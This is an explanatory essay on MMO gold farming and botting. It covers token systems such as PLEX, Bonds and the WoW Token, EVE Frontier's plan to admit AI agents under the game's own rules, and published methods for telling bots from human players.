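In December 2010 Jagex asked players whether they wanted the old rules back. A petition drew 1.2 million votes in less than 24 hours, and Gerhard, in *Wilderness and Free Trade Referendum*, then invited all current and former players to a formal vote. More than 91 percent of over 1.2 million voters chose to restore both free trade and the Wilderness, according to Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011). RuneScape Wiki's *Wilderness and Free Trade Vote* puts the opposition at 7 percent. Caoili (2011) reported that Jagex justified the reversal by saying it could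 now detect cheats quickly.

Jagex had expected botting to increase after it lifted the limits, and by October it was admitting that it was losing ground to the bots and preparing the bot nuke. Bots declined when Jagex imposed the limits and multiplied after it lifted them, which is some of the best evidence that the limits had worked. The evidence is imperfect because the bot programs had three years to improve between the two changes.

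In November 2011 Jagex brought back a narrower limit. Under its *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, a newly created free account could give away no more than 25,000 coins in 24 hours, so an account would need 40 days to give away a million. Jagex thought this would make disposable accounts a hundred times less useful to farmers. The rule is a fair answer to the complaint about lost freedoms because it left existing players alone, although it still restricted real beginners.

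### Selling currency officially

In a 2008 statement quoted by EVE News 24 (2014), CCP accepted that "there will always be demand for ISK". That November it introduced PLEX (Pilot's License Extension), an item worth 30 days of game time that players could buy for cash and sell to each other for ISK. Jagex followed with Bonds in 2013 and Blizzard with the WoW Token in 2015.

All three work in much the same way. Suppose one player has money but no gold, and another has 40,000 gold and a subscription about to run out. The Token costs $20 and sells for 30,000 gold, the guide price when Blizzard launched it.

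| Step | Player with cash | Player with gold | Gold held by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | No gold | 40,000 gold | 40,000 |
| The first player pays Blizzard $20 | A Token | 40,000 gold | 40,000 |
| The second player buys the Token in the game's auction house | 30,000 gold | 10,000 gold and a Token | 40,000 |
| The second player redeems it | 30,000 gold | 10,000 gold and 30 days of play | 40,000 |

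The 30,000 gold that the first player receives comes from the second player, so Blizzard creates none. *The Way of the PLEX* (GM Grimmi, 2009) points out that every PLEX on EVE's market also began as a player's purchase. *An Important Message from Mod MMG* (Jagex, 2013) announced a charge of 10 percent of a Bond's market value for reselling one, which made Bonds a small gold sink.

A black-market sale also just moves gold between players, but the farmer's bots produced that gold to sell it, so it would not otherwise have existed. Tokens can encourage some extra production too, because players who pay for their subscription in gold have a reason to earn more.

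The token also sets a legal price for currency:

*legal price of currency = cash price of the token ÷ currency it sells for*

Few people would pay an illicit seller more than the legal price of gold, since the seller might cheat them and the operator might ban them. The more gold a token fetches, the lower that legal price falls. An operator can therefore put pressure on illicit sellers by giving players more uses for tokens. CCP let players spend PLEX on moving characters between accounts, on training several characters at once and on tickets to its annual festival.

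### How far the black market shrank

Black-market prices for World of Warcraft gold fell sharply when the Token arrived. Eurogamer's *World of Warcraft and the battle against black market gold* reports that a regular buyer had paid about $300 for 300,000 gold a month earlier, and that the going rate was now about $160. A Chinese gold-selling firm with around 60 staff admitted that the Token had hurt its business, half of which was in World of Warcraft. But G2G, a marketplace where players sell gold to each other, had noticed little change. Botters were complaining on their forums about the lower prices sellers offered them, so some of the loss had reached the people who ran the bots.

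In EVE, illicit web shops advertised ISK at close to the legal price. On 16 April 2014, a billion ISK cost $24.33 through PLEX, according to The Nosy Gamer, and the median price at 18 illicit shops was $23.92. Half of those shops charged more than the legal price. In another post, The Nosy Gamer tracked 67 sellers on Player Auctions every day for three months. They sold 2.74 trillion ISK for almost $44,500, or about $16 a billion, so buyers there paid much less than the web shops advertised.

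Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022), in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, collected illicit prices for coins in Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game that Jagex keeps close to its 2007 form. A million coins cost 49.5 cents on average. The paper gives the legal price as $1.45 in one place and an average of $4.17 in another, both far higher than the illicit price.

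| Market | Legal price | Illicit price | Saving for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World of Warcraft, 300,000 gold, 2015 | $240–300 at American Token prices | About $160 | 33–47% |
| EVE web shops, 1 billion ISK, April 2014 | $24.33 | $23.92 | 2% |
| EVE sales on Player Auctions, 1 billion ISK, early 2014 | $24.33 in April | About $16.24 | 33% |
| Old School RuneScape, 1 million coins, 2021–22 | $1.45 or $4.17 | $0.495 | 66% or 88% |

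An official token therefore limits what farmers can charge, but it drives them out only if the legal price falls below their costs. In Old School RuneScape, farmers could apparently still make a living selling coins at a third of the legal price or less. Jagex could not simply lower the legal price, because players decide how many coins a Bond is worth.

There is also a limit to how hard an operator can push. One EVE player commented under The Nosy Gamer's post that he needed about 3 billion ISK a month. He used to raise it by selling six PLEX at 500 million each, but at 700 million he needed to sell only four. A higher price can therefore reduce the supply of tokens unless it attracts new sellers. The Nosy Gamer's *New Changes to PLEX* (2025) describes problems with supply, although the average price had risen only 18 percent in ten months. CCP now actively manages this market and calls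 itself "a central bank of sorts" in *Global PLEX Market and Friction-Free Trade*.

Jagex announced that Bonds had cut gold farming by 81 percent in a month, Guthrie reported in *RuneScape winning war on gold farming*. MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* specifies that the wealth generated by farming fell by over 80 percent. Jagex did not explain how it had measured this, and it had introduced better bot detection the same year, so Bonds may account for only part of the fall.

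The two policies can support each other, because a ban on buying is easier to accept when there is a legal way to get the same thing. When CCP confiscated illicit ISK, many of the buyers cancelled their payments to the seller and spent the money on PLEX, according to CCP's *Team Security RMT Update*. CCP took back 1.5 trillion ISK from buyers in three weeks, and only about ten buyers closed their accounts in response.

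Illicit trade has continued after the launch of every one of these tokens. Years after introducing Bonds, Jagex announced new measures against gold buyers, explaining in *Game Integrity* that "buyers fuel demand". Annila, Saari and Rintala (2026) show in *Botting industry in online multiplayer games* that third-party sellers still openly offer Old School RuneScape gold. Blizzard closed 73,057 World of Warcraft accounts for cheating or exploitation in two weeks in 2023, eight years after the first Token, though some versions of the game still had no Token then.

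Taxing the farmers' sales is another option, but a small tax achieves little. In December 2021 Jagex began taking 1 percent of most sales on Old School RuneScape's central marketplace, where farmers turn their goods into coins. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues found no change in the illicit price and concluded that the tax had not meaningfully affected the trade. But 1 percent of 49.5 cents is half a cent, which would have been hard to detect when sellers' prices ranged from 45 to 58 cents. The researchers also had no data on how much gold the sellers sold.

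### Binding goods and removing the chore

Designers can also stop farmers from selling items by making them "bind on pickup", which means they stay with the character who first takes them. The blogger Tobold proposed treating gold this way and making auctions anonymous, so that players could not pass money to a friend by overpaying for a worthless item. Koster replied in *Does trading suck?* that this would not be enough, and that designers would also have to bind every item in the world and remove healing, grouping and every other way for one player to help another.

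Koster was right that sellers can switch from goods to services. Gold has limited use in World of Warcraft because the best equipment comes from raids, difficult battles that players fight in large groups. Eurogamer found sellers offering places in those groups. But escorting a customer through a raid takes skilled players several hours and is much harder to automate than mining. Binding the best goods will not end real-money trading, but it can make bots less useful to sellers.

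A different remedy is to redesign the work that people want to automate. Game Developer's *What do bots tell us about MMORPG design?*, an essay by a member of the site's community, argues that players rarely ask a program to do the fun part for them. If one wolf in a hundred carries a treasure, finding it means killing many wolves, a task better suited to a bot. The essay suggests showing players which creature has the treasure and making that creature hard to kill. It also suggests letting characters train out of other players' sight while their owners sleep, which would give ordinary players one of the benefits of a bot without crowding the hunting grounds. The rewards from this training would have to be impossible to sell, though, or a farmer could profit by opening a thousand accounts and leaving them all to train.

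Some mobile games and a few PC MMOs already include automatic play. *The Second Coming Of The Bots*, a column on MMOs.com, calls this "a complete surrender". Built-in automatic play removes the advantage of using a forbidden program, but developers who add it are admitting that part of their game is not worth playing.

Jagex has made more modest changes. Its *Protecting Game Integrity* proposed that only characters with a Magic level of 68 should be able to pick up dragonstones in an Old School RuneScape training area where bots were competing with players. Characters already needed that level to enchant dragonstone jewellery. After each ban, a farmer would have to train a new account to level 68 before it could earn anything there. Beginners would also lose access to the stones, but they could still use the training area.

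Blizzard did the opposite with Diablo III, an action game in which players kill monsters hoping they will drop better equipment. It ran two auction houses where players could sell their finds, one for gold and one for real money. Full Cleared's *Diablo III Auction House Officially Closed* (2014) explains that Blizzard wanted to give players a safe alternative to third-party websites. Blizzard also made good equipment drop less often because players could now buy it. Many players looked up a strong set of equipment online and bought the pieces, and then nothing they found themselves seemed any good.

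Blizzard closed both auction houses on 18 March 2014. Blizzard's Hight wrote in *Diablo III Auction House Update* that they had been convenient and secure but undermined the game's purpose, to "kill monsters to get cool loot". Blizzard closed the gold auction house as well as the real-money one, which suggests that real money was not the only problem. Buying equipment had become too good a substitute for finding it. A real-money auction house also doesn't remove a farmer's profit, because it gives the farmer a legal place to sell. By contrast, a player who supplies gold for a WoW Token receives game time, which a farm cannot use to pay its workers.

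### Paying for an advantage

Mark Gerhard, who wanted every RuneScape player's half hour of play to count equally, also signed the announcement of Bonds. A player who buys a Bond with real money can sell it for coins that someone else spent many hours earning. Jagex used to state in its rules that a person's real-life status should not affect their success in the game, but it had deleted that passage in April 2012, after it began selling chances to win items and experience.

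Players of World of Warcraft's Classic versions, which recreate the game's early years, felt betrayed in the same way. Den of Geek's *World of Warcraft Tokens Are the Final Failure For the Classic Experiment* reports the widespread view that the Token let Blizzard take money that used to go to illicit sellers, while still banning those sellers' customers. GamesRadar's *MMO fans lament reintroduction of World of Warcraft's most hated item* describes a raiding group that auctioned a ring for gold that would have cost about $13,000 in Tokens.

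Blizzard replied that it could not reduce the demand for gold, so the choice was between legal purchases and illegal ones that also paid for bots, stolen accounts and card fraud. It added that gold mattered less in this version of Classic because a few evenings of ordinary play covered a character's expenses. The argument is convincing for players who already bought gold, but legal sales also attract people who would never have dealt with a criminal or risked a ban. World of Warcraft's lead designer, Ion Hazzikostas, told Eurogamer that some players now had a proper amount of gold for the first time. A token can therefore reduce botting while increasing how much advantage players buy. People may accept that trade-off if they object to bots because of the damage they do, but they have little reason to if they object to any shortcut.

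Tokens also give bot owners a new use for their gold. The owner of a single bot can farm all night, buy a Token and play for free without dealing with an illicit seller. A commercial farm can pay its subscriptions the same way. At 2015 prices in the United States, a Token cost gold that would have sold illicitly for $11 to $13, while a month's subscription cost about $15. A farmer who sold through a middleman would have received less than $11 to $13 for the gold, and so saved more by using the Token.

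The price of tokens partly remedies the problem. When bots buy tokens, they raise the amount of gold each one fetches, which lowers the legal price of gold and cuts into the profits of the farms that sell it. However, honest players who pay for their subscriptions in gold then have to earn more of it each month.

Nobody seems to know what share of bots are run only for their owners' own use. One reader of The Nosy Gamer guessed that sales for real money accounted for only a few percent of botting in EVE. If so, even a token that ended all such sales would have left most of EVE's bots running. In 2009 GM Grimmi presented PLEX as half of a campaign whose other half was bans and confiscation.

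## The case for admitting agents under the game's own rules

After years of banning bots and undercutting gold sellers in EVE Online, CCP, now called Fenris Creations, is trying another approach in EVE Frontier, a space survival MMO it is developing. The game's director, who goes by FC Goodfella, explained the approach in a 2026 developer post, *AI, Automation and Agency on the Frontier*. According to BlockchainGamer.biz's *How EVE Frontier's game director is thinking about AI agents*, he argues that players always use powerful tools in ways designers did not expect, and that relying on detection and bans leads to an endless arms race that takes engineers away from making a good game. Jagex's bot nuke supports this complaint, because it took long preparation and worked only temporarily. Goodfella would rather assume that automated players will come and design the world with them in mind.

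Goodfella wants intelligence to exist "within the Frontier, not above it", so that a program faces the same costs and dangers as a person. The company's licence for EVE Online, by contrast, forbids botting with macros or other software, as the game's *Team Security* reminds players. Goodfella's post still gives only a general direction, and BlockchainGamer.biz calls it "more a manifesto than a blueprint".

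### Worlds that already allowed scripts

LegendMUD took a similar approach when it allowed autohunting but made it dangerous. Screeps, a strategy MMO released in 2016, goes further and makes scripting the whole game. Players write programs, usually in JavaScript, that control small units that gather energy, build and fight. The programs run on the game's servers day and night, so a player can gain territory while asleep. Each account gets a limited amount of processor time per turn, although paying players can get more. Nobody can complain that a rival uses a bot, because everyone does, but people who don't want to program have little reason to join.

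Other people have used bots to fill empty worlds. In *Ten serwer World of Warcraft wymknął się wszelkim schematom*, Piwoński (2026) reported in June on a private World of Warcraft server that a Reddit user had populated with 1,800 bots. Private servers are copies of a game that fans run without the operator's permission. The creator says the bots complete quests, gain levels, form groups and explore much as ordinary players do. A system called Playerbots supplies the characters, and DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, lets them chat with people and with each other. The creator is not a programmer and set up almost the whole server with step-by-step help from an AI.

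Screeps and the private server both avoid the conflict that bots cause in an ordinary MMO. In Screeps, every player has a bot. On the private server, one person runs all the bots and has said so publicly, so they are much like NPCs. EVE Frontier is attempting something harder, because people with agents would compete for the same resources as people without them, and each agent would work for its own principal.

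### How EVE Frontier makes automation expensive

Most actions in EVE Frontier burn fuel, according to its developer's whitepaper. Burning fuel also produces heat, which can impair a ship and reveal its position to enemies. The game's *FAQ* explains that ordinary activity uses fuel slowly and aggressive action uses it faster, so a pilot under attack must decide whether to save fuel and flee or burn it and fight. A bot that repeats a pointless action in most MMOs uses a little of its owner's electricity, but in EVE Frontier it would also use up fuel that someone had to mine or buy.

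Pilots also have to risk attack to get information. Objects block their view and scans give imperfect data, so they have to go to an area to find out what is there. In CGMagazine's *Learning More About EVE Frontier*, a developer said that obstacles should stop shots as well. Rules like these could hinder the sort of bot that used to read monsters' positions straight from RuneScape's client, but only if the server withholds a hidden ship's position until a player has scanned it. If the client already has the position but doesn't display it, a bot can still find it.

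EVE Frontier's designers also try to discourage multiboxing, which CCP defined in 2014, according to EVE News 24, as playing several characters at once across a number of accounts. EVE Online players do this for scouting, hauling and mining, and mining leaves them plenty of time to watch a second window. In EVE Frontier, the designers have tried to make flying and fighting so demanding that looking away from one ship is risky. They have not forbidden second accounts, but a second account should be worth less if its owner cannot fly both ships well. The developer claims on EVE Frontier's website that skilled manual piloting "can outgun numerical advantage".

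Finally, the game makes its world hard to predict. Chance affects manufacturing, combat, travel and equipment wear for people and autonomous agents alike, and the supply of resources shifts over time. The whitepaper describes adapting to these changes as a key advantage of human players over "single-minded autonomous bots".

### What the machines keep

A program doesn't get tired, and fuel costs only partly offset this advantage. Suppose a human pilot earns 100 credits an hour and plays for two hours a day. A simple script earns 70 an hour because it handles unexpected events poorly, while a skilled agent earns 100. The script and the agent run for 23 hours a day. These figures are invented and exclude the cost of running the agent's language model.

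| Daily profit | Person | Simple script | Skilled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel is free | 200 | 1,610 | 2,300 |
| Fuel costs 60 an hour | 80 | 230 | 920 |
| Fuel costs 75 an hour | 50 | 115 loss | 575 |

Fuel costs hurt the script most because it has the smallest margin. When fuel costs 75 credits an hour, the script loses money, and so would a human beginner who earned 70 credits an hour. Fuel costs penalize bad play by humans and bots alike. But the skilled agent earns 11.5 times as much as the person at every fuel price, because it plays 11.5 times as long.

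The design therefore depends on machines playing worse than people. Scripts often did, struggling when monsters appeared in unpredictable places. Language-model agents adapt better. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents were put into a newly generated world of Minecraft, a game of mining, building and fighting. They defeated its final boss, a dragon, in just over 27 hours, but died 605 times. EVE Frontier is meant to make losses hurt, so agents that learned by dying this often would be expensive to run there.

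Fuel doesn't make a large fleet less profitable per ship either. If one agent makes 40 credits an hour after fuel, ten agents make 400, at least until they use up the nearby asteroids or drive down the price of what they sell. Each agent needs its own ship, but the accounts will be free, since the developer plans to make the game free to play at launch.

The demand for constant attention limits a person with five ships much more than it limits five agents with one ship each. If EVE Frontier makes a second ship too hard for a person to manage, some players will want an agent to fly it. In a forum post titled *Feature Suggestion*, an EVE Online player asked for AI pilots to run second accounts, which would offer "the benefits of multiboxing without the tedium".

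Fast combat may be a better defence against language models, which take time to choose each action. Scarr (2026) reports in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of "Living Games" to the Test* that Google DeepMind is using EVE to study, among other things, the limits of agents that must respond almost instantly. But an agent can write a program to do the quick work, and the Minecraft team wrote 2,783 such programs.

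Machines also keep their advantage in calculation. The scouting rules stop them from getting information for free, but in the whitepaper the developer expects players to use exploration data to build better models of where resources will appear. Explorers will be able to sell their charts, so an agent's owner could buy information that somebody else took the risk of collecting. The developer also plans to record kills on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can alter. Programs could read these records almost as soon as a fight ended and work out which routes were dangerous.

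### Players without agents

People who prefer to play without an agent may fall behind. Players already feel pressure to automate because others do, and a game that accepts agents could make that pressure even stronger.

One reply is that language models make automation available to more people. According to BlockchainGamer.biz, some participants at a recent event for building Smart Assemblies, structures whose behaviour players can reprogram, used AI to make modifications that would previously have required much more technical skill. The developer could also give everyone some automated help. In its post, it imagines drones that do specialised work in a base, scouts, and a ship's assistant limited to what the ship could plausibly know. These would help people who want less routine work, but would do little for someone who likes mining by hand and has to sell ore in competition with thousands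 of drones.

Agents also vary in price. The Minecraft run described in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) cost about $520 in model fees, or nearly $5 an hour for each agent. At that rate, three hours with one agent would cost about as much as a month's subscription to World of Warcraft. A farm whose bots earn 50 cents an hour could not afford that, but a rich player who wants to win a war might. A farm could also pay for an agent to write a good script once, then run it for almost nothing.

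The game's own costs are also harder on people with little money. To make the best fuel, players need a mining lens, which they buy with a cryptocurrency token called $EVE. They use the lens to extract a raw material from rifts in space, then refine it. Beginners can start with poorer fuel, but large ships and bases benefit greatly from the better kind.

The whitepaper proposes a limit on what a lens can cost in dollars:

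*price of a lens = tokens per lens × token price, up to a fixed cap*

In its example, a lens costs five tokens and the developer expects a token to be worth about $0.67 in the long run, so a lens should cost about $3.33. The cap is one and a half times that, or $5. If speculation drove the token to $2, a lens would cost $5 instead of $10. The cap protects a beginner from price spikes, but it equally protects a company with a thousand agents, which can treat lenses as a business expense.

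Players who can't spend $5 will be able to earn LUX, the ordinary in-game currency, and exchange it for $EVE. They would then be spending time instead of money, and agents have much more time. If agents sold large amounts of LUX for $EVE, each $EVE token would cost more LUX, and people would have to play longer for every lens.

The developer also plans to let players exchange $EVE outside the game, which would give farms a legal way to turn their output into money. Real-money trading would no longer be a black market, but it could become more profitable.

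The developer could respond by charging agents more for fuel or limiting their hours. But any rule that favours people requires the developer to know which accounts belong to agents, and gives the agents' owners a reason to hide it. This brings back the detection problem that Goodfella wants to escape. The alternative is to apply the same rules to everyone and accept that some agents will do better than most people.

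### Rules that nobody can change

Rules for automation sometimes need fixing, as Origin found with the fees on Ultima Online's vendors. EVE Frontier's developer wants to put the most basic laws of its world on a blockchain, where even the company could not alter them. Players could then build a business without worrying that the company would change the laws it depended on. But if agents found a profitable loophole in one of those laws, the company could not simply fix it as Origin did.

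The developer looks for such problems before launch by running the world in cycles, each ending with the world's complete destruction and a fresh start. This lets it try different economic rules and see how players exploit them. The cycles are a sensible way to find obvious mistakes, but they are less likely to reveal what professional farms would do, because farms have little reason to invest in a world the developer will soon wipe.

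EVE Frontier also needs to attract human players. PC Gamer's *EVE Online's survival spinoff Frontier is a hardcore space sim* describes an "uphill battle winning goodwill" among EVE Online players, many of whom wonder why they should play a cryptocurrency spin-off. A small test population cannot show how the rules would work with many humans and many agents.

### The plan with Google DeepMind

Fenris hopes to learn more through research with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, set out the plan in August:

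| Stage | Where the agents play | Who else is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An offline copy of EVE Online | No live players |
| 2 | EVE Frontier | People, in a persistent world |
| 3, only if the agents' capabilities are mature | EVE Online and EVE Vanguard, a first-person game set in the same universe | The games' existing players |

In an announcement reposted in Raptor Group's *Eve Online* (2026), the company had promised EVE Online's players that the initial research would stay off Tranquility, the game's live server. DeepMind wants to study how agents keep learning without forgetting old skills, remember events over long periods, plan for weeks or years, and deal with others through trade, negotiation and conflict. Researchers could test much of the memory and planning on an offline copy, but not how people react when an agent outbids them or breaks a promise, which is why the second stage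 matters.

Fenris Creations (2026) wants agents to live "alongside real people, with real consequences" in EVE Frontier, and contrasts this with short simulations that end and reset. It argues that debts and reputations persist in the EVE games. But until launch, EVE Frontier also resets at the end of each cycle. An agent that cheats its neighbours near the end of a cycle has less to lose than one that will have to trade with them for years. The experiment may therefore be most useful after launch, when the world is permanent.

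The research would also leave part of Goodfella's argument untested. DeepMind's agents would have a known principal that has agreed to work with the operator. A farmer's agents would be there to make money, and their owner might have a hundred more. It would be encouraging if people got along well with the research agents, but it wouldn't show that the game can absorb a gold farm.

Before moving agents into the live games, Fenris would need to know whether players in the second stage were better off and whether they stayed, as well as whether the agents had become good enough. Moufarek and Bolton describe the aim of the last stage as "enriching human play", but a more capable agent could also be a tougher competitor.

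By August the two companies had held a two-day workshop and were building prototypes. Fenris had hired Áslaug Arna Sigurbjörnsdóttir, a former Icelandic justice minister, to work with laboratories, universities and policymakers on the research in EVE Frontier. A Gemini-based system was already helping beginners in EVE Online with answers drawn from other players' advice. EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* describes a 320 km race in which the game's developers tried out AI pilots. But the study of people and agents living together in the game had yet to begin.

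In early November Fenris cut nine full-time jobs from the EVE Frontier team. The company told reporters that it wanted "a more focused development structure" and that the game remained in active development, according to statements collected in The Nosy Gamer's *Nine Employees Laid Off The EVE Frontier Development Team* (2026). The blogger suspects that Fenris wants to spend as little as possible on the game. Fenris said the cuts would not affect its other games and declined to give further details. The second stage of the research now depends on a smaller team finishing a game that people want to play.

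## Whether operators can tell bots from people

An operator needs to know which accounts bots control, whether it bans bots or admits them on special terms. The better it can recognise them, the stronger the case for a ban. If it often mistakes human players for bots (false positives), a ban punishes the players it should protect.

### Where operators look

An operator can install a program, such as Blizzard's Warden, on the player's computer to search for known bots or for software that reads the game's memory. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*, compare this method to antivirus software and consider it easy for bot makers to evade. The program also slows the computer down. Some bots connect directly to the game's server without running the official game, so there is nothing to inspect on their owners' computers.

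The operator can instead study the server's own records. The server has to process every kill, trade and step anyway, and a bot maker cannot edit those records. The operator can also change its analysis without installing anything on players' computers. But the records only describe what a character did, so the operator has to infer whether a person or a bot was controlling it.

For years, when operators weren't sure whether a character was a bot, a game master (a staff member with special powers in the game) would start a conversation with it and see whether it replied sensibly. This was slow and could offend innocent players.

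### Timing

A bot usually acts when a timer runs out or when a message arrives from the server, so its actions follow a rhythm. In *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues looked for this rhythm in the network traffic of Ragnarok Online, a fantasy MMO. They recorded 206 hours of play by four people and two popular bot programs. With one of the bots, most gaps between messages were multiples of a sixteenth of a second, while people's gaps were irregular. People, unlike the bots, also sent fewer commands when the connection was slow.

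The researchers combined two tests of this rhythm. When they required both tests to agree before calling a player a bot, they accused no humans and classified 90 percent of the samples correctly. When one test was enough, they missed fewer than 1 percent of the bots and classified 95 percent of the samples correctly. But the study had only four human players, two of whom appear to have written the paper, so its results are weak evidence of how often the method would accuse humans in a game with a million players.

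Bot makers can adapt their bots' timing to avoid detection, but the bots then work more slowly. In one of the researchers' simulations, a bot that disguised its rhythm took about four times as long to do the same work, so its owner would need about four accounts to earn what one had earned before.

### Repetition

A more robust method is to measure how much a character repeats itself. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *You Are a Game Bot!*, did this in three of NCSoft's MMOs: Lineage, Aion, and Blade & Soul. They calculated a score called self-similarity as follows:

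1. Take a week of the character's records and divide it into five-minute windows.
2. In each window, count how often each kind of event occurred, such as killing a monster or picking up an item.
3. Reduce the counts to a single number, their cosine similarity to a list of ones. It equals 1 if every kind of event occurred equally often, and it is lower if a few kinds dominate.
4. Find the standard deviation of these numbers, σ, which measures how much they vary from window to window.
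5. Halve σ and subtract it from 1.

In symbols, for *n* kinds of event:

*cosine similarity = sum of the counts ÷ (√n × √sum of the squared counts)*

*self-similarity = 1 − σ/2*

The invented example below has three windows and three kinds of event: kills, items picked up and chat messages.

| | Bot's counts | Cosine similarity | Person's counts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 10, 10, 0 | 0.82 | 10, 10, 0 | 0.82 |
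| Window 2 | 10, 10, 0 | 0.82 | 0, 0, 5 | 0.58 |
| Window 3 | 10, 10, 0 | 0.82 | 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 |
| σ | | 0 | | 0.17 |
| Self-similarity | | 1.00 | | 0.91 |

The score doesn't reflect which events occurred, so ten kills and ten chat messages count the same as ten kills and ten items. A character that stands idle all week also scores as perfectly repetitive. The researchers therefore added 13 other measurements, including hours played, level and number of trades, and used a statistical model to combine them all into a probability that the character was a bot.

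To test the model, the researchers needed characters they knew to be bots or people. Game masters made themselves invisible and watched a random sample. At least two judged each character independently, and the researchers kept only those on which all the judges agreed. This left 650 bots and 549 people.

They then measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen person. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. Self-similarity alone achieved 83 to 96 percent, depending on the game, and the full model achieved 94 to 99 percent. These results probably overstate performance a little, because the test excluded the hardest cases, the characters that game masters disagreed about.

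Repetition is a good signal of a bot because a bot that varied its routine would earn less. Characters with higher self-similarity earned more gold. The researchers estimated that a Lineage bot had to run for about 120 hours a month just to cover its subscription. NCSoft used the system in live games and blocked more than 15,000 bot users.

Some bots still escaped detection. On one newly opened server, gold sold for at least ten times the usual price, and many bots ran for less than 10 hours a week, compared with an average of about 160. The model could also miss people who played by hand for part of the day and left a bot running for a few hours. Lee and colleagues accepted this because they considered organised farms more harmful.

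### Company and money

Bots also group and trade differently from people. Kang and colleagues studied 88 days of Aion records from 2010, covering 49,739 characters, 7,702 of which NCSoft had banned as bots. People joined groups with many different players, usually for a couple of hours at a time. Bots stayed with the same few partners, and 80 percent of them averaged more than four hours per group. Five bots did little but collect goods that other bots mailed to them.

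The researchers combined 62 measurements covering play time, activity and social ties. People hardly ever harvested more than 1,000 items in a day, for example, while 60 percent of bots harvested more than 5,000. The best model's labels matched NCSoft's bans for 96.06 percent of characters, but even labeling every character human would have scored about 84.5 percent. The model found only 74 percent of the banned bots, although about 96 percent of the characters it flagged had been banned.

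A farm can change how its bots fight and whom they befriend, but it still has to gather wealth and transfer it. Park, Lee and Kim (2019), in *Show Me Your Account*, tried to detect bots from their finances alone. They trained a neural network on Aion records from 2010, using nine measurements of each character's finances, such as cash in hand, cash in the bank and the value of goods sent by mail. The network detected 98.3 percent of the bots, and 92.2 percent of the characters it flagged were bots. Its overall accuracy was 94.7 percent.

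The network missed far fewer bots than Kang and colleagues' model, but a somewhat larger share of the players it flagged were not bots. Park and colleagues thought this acceptable because they intended the network to produce a list of suspects for staff to check. The network is weak at detecting bots that work only for their owners and never have to deliver anything to a customer.

### Bans are not the truth

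Kang and colleagues measured their model against NCSoft's bans, which leave out bots the company has not caught and may include innocent people. The researchers therefore have to count it as an error when the model finds an uncaught bot, and as a success when it flags a person who was wrongly banned. As a result, a model can score well by learning to imitate the company's ban decisions.

The 74 percent figure has the same problem. It is a share of only the bots NCSoft had already found, and nobody knows how many others there were. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that the list was incomplete. They suggested that some of the accounts their model wrongly flagged, according to the list, were bots awaiting a ban, and they found bots among those accounts when they looked more closely. They also suggested that some of the listed accounts the model missed belonged to people who used a bot only occasionally.

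*Understand Watchdogs* (Park, Park and Kim, 2020) explains that NCSoft corrected its labels when players convinced it that they were human. The paper's data covers almost the same dates in Aion as the earlier paper's and only 209 fewer players, at 49,530, but it contains 6,213 bots instead of 7,702. If the later data is a trimmed copy of the earlier data, the labels of at least 1,280 characters, or one in six of the original bots, changed from bot to human. The papers do not explain the difference, which may have another cause.

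People who play a great deal are the most likely to be mistaken for bots. *Understand Watchdogs* examined the people a model had misclassified this way and found that they gained experience and collected items at an unusual rate. When the researchers put these heavy players in a separate category, false positives fell from 881 to 327. But they had defined the category from the model's mistakes, so this might work less well on new players. RuneScape's top players, who play 13 hours a day, would be an obvious test.

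Judgments by game masters, like those Lee and colleagues collected, are better evidence than a ban list because they do not depend on what an existing detector caught. They also take a lot of work to collect, so the samples contain hundreds of characters instead of tens of thousands.

### How many innocent people

Even a small error rate matters when most players are human. Suppose a game has one million accounts and 2 percent are bots, which makes 20,000 bots and 980,000 people. The operator's detector finds 90 percent of the bots. The number of innocent people it accuses depends on its false-positive rate, the share of humans it mistakes for bots:

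| False-positive rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | People as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 18,000 | 98 | 0.5% |

The detector wrongly flags 1 percent of people as bots, yet if the operator bans everyone it flags, more than a third of the bans will be wrong.

The published results look less impressive for the same reason. In Kang and colleagues' data, about 15 percent of characters were bots. Their figures imply that the model wrongly flagged roughly 0.6 percent of the humans. In a game where only 2 percent of characters were bots, 71 percent of the characters flagged by the same model would be bots, instead of 96 percent.

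Operators also run their detectors repeatedly. If a person has a 0.1 percent chance of being falsely accused each week, and each week is independent, the chance over a year is about 5 percent. The true figure would be lower, because the same unusual players would tend to be accused repeatedly.

Human review reduces the number of people wrongly banned. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, reviewers would have 27,800 cases to examine. If they cleared nine in ten of the flagged people and mistakenly cleared one in twenty of the flagged bots, the operator would ban 17,100 bots and 980 people. At five minutes a case, the reviews would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year of work for one employee.

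### NCSoft's reviewers

NCSoft has tried giving some of this work to a language model. *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs* (Son and Kim, 2025) describes a system for catching levelling bots in three of the company's mobile MMOs. The system starts with the number of minutes a character took to reach each level, up to level 50. Bots that follow the same efficient route level up at nearly the same pace, so the system looks for groups of three or more characters with closely matching times.

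GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then receives the times for each group and is instructed to compare them and remove from the group anyone who looks like an ordinary player. Human moderators view graphs of the remaining characters' progress and make the final decision. The researchers also tried giving GPT-4o the raw records without grouping the characters first, but the results were unreliable.

They tested the system on two weeks of records from January 2025. To check the groups, they counted the separate sets of accounts in each one, placing accounts in the same set if shared login details linked them. A count of 1 suggests that a single owner controlled the whole group.

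| Game | Characters flagged per day before GPT-4o's check | After | Separate sets per group before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 92 | 50 | 2.66 | 1.80 |
| G2 | 72 | 47 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
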